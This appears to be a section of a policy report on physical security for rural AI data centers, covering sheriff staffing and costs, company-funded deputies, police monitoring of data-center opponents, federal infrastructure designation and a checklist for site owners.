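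If 5,000 construction workers moved into a hypothetical county of 20,000 to build a data center and called the police as often as residents do, calls would rise by a quarter. The county would need two or three more patrol deputies just to maintain its response times. It would need them in the first months of construction, when the company has paid little property tax and new recruits are still at the academy.

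Public meetings about data centers also take up deputies' time. In Cass County, North Dakota, which includes Fargo, Sheriff Jesse Jahner has attended several town halls on data centers and says his office is tracking them in case one turns violent, as a council meeting in Memphis recently did. He says the job is "to remain neutral and provide that public safety piece if it's needed" (Coen 2026, *Cass County Sheriff talks security at A.I. data center discussions*). Deputies might attend at a township board's request or as part of their usual rounds.

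A smaller county would find this harder. If both deputies on duty spend four hours at a zoning hearing, nobody is patrolling the rest of the county, and anyone can find out the date in advance. The sheriff should bring in off-duty deputies for those evenings, and the owner should post extra guards at the site.

### Who pays, and for what

Many counties compete for data centers by giving up revenue that might have paid for deputies. According to ACLED, at least 38 states offer the industry financial incentives. A county that agrees to reduce a project's property tax can still ask for a fixed yearly payment for public safety.

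| What the company pays for | What it adds to the response | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxes or a fixed yearly payment | Whatever the county board chooses to fund | The board may spend it on roads |
| Deputies for a patrol area around the site | A shorter drive, and help for neighbors too | They leave for emergencies elsewhere, and should |
| A sheriff's outpost near the site | A place to keep rifles, armor and keys | An empty building answers no calls |
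| Vehicles, radios, drones or body armor | Better protection and communication | Somebody has to train with them and replace them |
| Off-duty deputies at the gate | An armed officer who is there when an attack begins | The same tired people may be on patrol the next day |

Funding deputies is cheap for a company building on this scale. In the invented county, one extra patrol post takes 5.2 deputies. At an assumed $130,000 each per year, including benefits and a share of a car, the post costs about $676,000 a year, which is less than 0.01% of the cost of a $10 billion project.

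Suppose the extra post cuts the hypothetical data center's average wait for a deputy from 25 minutes to 10. If the delay stays at 12 minutes and both times still vary by 30 percent, the probability of interruption rises from 0.05 to 0.57. If the owner instead spends the money on doors and increases the delay to 20 minutes, the probability is 0.26. Doing both raises it to 0.80. With the extra post alone, the probability falls from 0.57 to 0.44 if the deputy is busy elsewhere one night in four and the old 25-minute response applies on those nights. Even when a deputy arrives in time, one deputy might be unable to stop the attackers.

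Off-duty details suit a hearing or a week of threats better than a permanent post. They look simpler because the county already has the deputies, but guarding one gate around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If the county's ten patrol deputies shared those hours, each would work almost 17 hours a week on top of a 42-hour average. Fewer would then volunteer for overtime when the sheriff needed them.

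The argument for having the company pay is that it creates the extra work and can easily afford it. Otherwise the county's residents bear the burden of protecting one of the richest industries in the world, through either taxes or longer waits for help. A deputy funded by the company also answers calls from nearby farms, which a private guard would not.

The objection to company-funded deputies is that the sheriff may start to treat the company as a client. Deputies whose jobs depend on a data center may have to police people who want to close it, and residents will notice who pays the salaries. Even without such payments, some opponents already think the police have taken sides. Tom's Hardware (2026) counted at least 37 arrests of data center protesters during the year, most of them for minor violations by people who had acted peacefully. One man arrested in Indiana after he refused to identify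 himself on the record called his arrest "a flex of power". *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests at public meetings and threats to officials.

The objection is serious, but it is mainly about how the company pays. A county can reduce the danger by taking the money into its general budget on a schedule fixed for several years, so that the company can't cut it after a decision it dislikes. The agreement should give the company no say over deployments or arrests. Deputies who work off duty for the company should not police protests against it, and another agency should investigate complaints about these deputies.

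The county should also publish the agreement, leaving out only tactical details. WSB-TV's reporters found that nondisclosure agreements between technology companies and governments in Georgia had kept information about data centers from the public. A secret payment to the police would make the project's opponents more suspicious.

### Watching the opponents

A Philadelphia police bulletin about threats to AI data centers caused a sharp dispute in 2026. It came from the department's fusion center, an office that collects intelligence and shares it with other agencies. In December 2025, analysts there wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, based partly on social media posts. The Intercept (2026) published the bulletin in June and described it as surveillance of Americans who speak out against data centers.

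The bulletin gives some support to both sides. Some posts discussed burning down data centers or visiting them with explosives, and the police would be negligent to ignore that. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any site near the city. They predicted that opposition might include vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", a list that combines a crime with constitutionally protected activity.

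A police spokesman told the Inquirer that such assessments do not treat lawful speech as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin another attempt to "demonize community opposition". An intelligence office of the US Capitol Police later wrote its own note on the subject but conceded that it was not investigating any threats to members of Congress motivated by data centers (*New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*).

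Hetznecker's objection is persuasive when the only evidence police have is criticism. The Counter Extremism Project suggests a better test, which is to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to attack and steps toward an attack. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating opposition to AI as a security problem will probably make violence more likely, because people who think they have no peaceful options are more likely to consider violent ones.

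Staying on good terms with a data center's critics can also help a rural sheriff learn about threats. In June, prosecutors charged five people with plotting to attack a martial arts event at the White House. Data centers were among the group's grievances, and the investigation began when one suspect's mother called the police. Neighbors may be the first to notice a strange van near a substation, but they are less likely to report it if a deputy has photographed them at a zoning meeting.

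The owner's agreement with the sheriff should therefore allow them to share reports of threats, break-ins, and drones over the site, but not the names of people who attend hearings, sign petitions, or photograph the building from a public road. If the owner hires a firm to monitor social media, the owner should give the police only posts that meet a test like the Counter Extremism Project's.

### Proposals for more protection

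Most federal proposals concern which agency in Washington is responsible for data centers. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with an agency that helps owners manage risks. Data centers fall partly under communications and partly under information technology. At the April hearing, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current system left unclear which agency should lead the response to an attack. MeriTalk reported that Congress was considering a designation for AI data centers.

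The witnesses differed on how much would change. According to CyberScoop, Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud companies, and Visner agreed that the country should treat data centers as critical infrastructure. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in a separate council for them. Scott Algeier, who runs an organization that technology companies use to share threat information, said data centers were already part of the discussions. Britain has already made data centers a separate sector.

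Montgomery's written recommendation was more modest, asking Congress to make the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explain where data centers fit now. He also testified that 40 percent of positions in CISA's key mission areas were vacant and that the president's budget would cut another $707 million. With so few staff and less money, CISA might do little for a new sector beyond holding meetings. Designating data centers as a sector would not help deputies reach a remote site faster, but it could help the site persuade police that it qualifies for protection against drones and give owners someone to call about a threat that crosses state lines.

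The American Security Project wants designation together with federal baselines for physical security. Those baselines would matter more if they were specific. The weak police requirement in the grid standard adopted after Metcalf shows the danger of vague ones. A useful baseline would require owners to detect intruders at the fence, delay them for longer than the measured police response, and report every serious intrusion. Those reports would also settle part of the dispute over how many attacks occur.

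The think tank estimates that the industry needs another $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030. ACLED counts about 3,000 US data centers planned or under construction, in addition to the 4,000 in operation. Splitting $2 billion equally among all 7,000 would give each about $286,000, which might pay for one unarmed guard post for a year. The money would do more good if owners concentrated it on the sites whose loss would harm the most people.

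Several counties and companies could instead share a regional response team. Keeping eight tactical officers on duty around the clock would take about 42 people at the invented county's staffing rate, and cost $5.4 million a year at $130,000 each. Six data centers could split that and pay $900,000 each. If the team took an average of 45 minutes to reach a site, the site would need to delay attackers for about 81 minutes to have a good chance of holding out. The team would also help with hostage-takings and other emergencies across the region, and because it was full-time, it could train far more than the part-time teams most rural counties rely on. But the plan would fail if two sites were attacked at once, and the team would spend nearly all its time on other work.

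For about the same $900,000, an owner could employ nine armed guards at $100,000 each, enough to staff two hardened posts at all hours. Guards would be there from the first minute of an attack, and Sandia's simulations suggest that two such guards can greatly improve the odds for responders who arrive later. But guards with rifles are also a danger at a site that attracts protesters, and one bad shooting could harm the company more than a burned generator would. An owner who hires them should keep them away from demonstrations and leave the crowd to the police.

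Guards, doors and spare equipment are the better investment for most rural sites, because they work even if deputies are busy. A regional team makes sense where several large sites are close together. The Counter Extremism Project recommends information sharing between operators, utilities and local police as a first step. This costs so little that an owner doesn't need to wait for Congress.

### An order of work for a rural site

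1. *Decide what the site can afford to lose.* List the work that could move to another data center within an hour, and the work that couldn't. Test the move before relying on it.
2. *Ask about the police before buying the land.* Find out which agency covers each gate, who was on duty on ten recent nights, and how long the slowest tenth of urgent responses took. A cheap site an hour from the nearest free deputy may not be cheap after paying for guards.
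3. *Compare the times.* As a first check, delay should be about 1.8 times the average response, calculated once for a single deputy and again for the tactical team. If the design can't reach the second figure, plan as though the tactical team will arrive after the damage.
4. *Protect the equipment outside the building.* Put transformers, fuel and cooling behind solid walls and out of sight of public roads. Settle with the utility who watches the substation and who calls the police.
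5. *Agree on payment in public.* Do it before construction crews arrive, since the county will need the deputies by then.
6. *Write the agreement with the sheriff.* Include the limits on sharing information about opponents, and a rule for when the owner brings in extra guards.
7. *Practice during construction.* Copper thieves will probably test the alarms before anyone else does. Use each theft to check how long the guard took to call and how long the deputy took to come.
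8. *Hold a night call-out drill before the servers arrive.* If the responders miss the times in the plan, add guards or delay first, and only then bring in the expensive machines.
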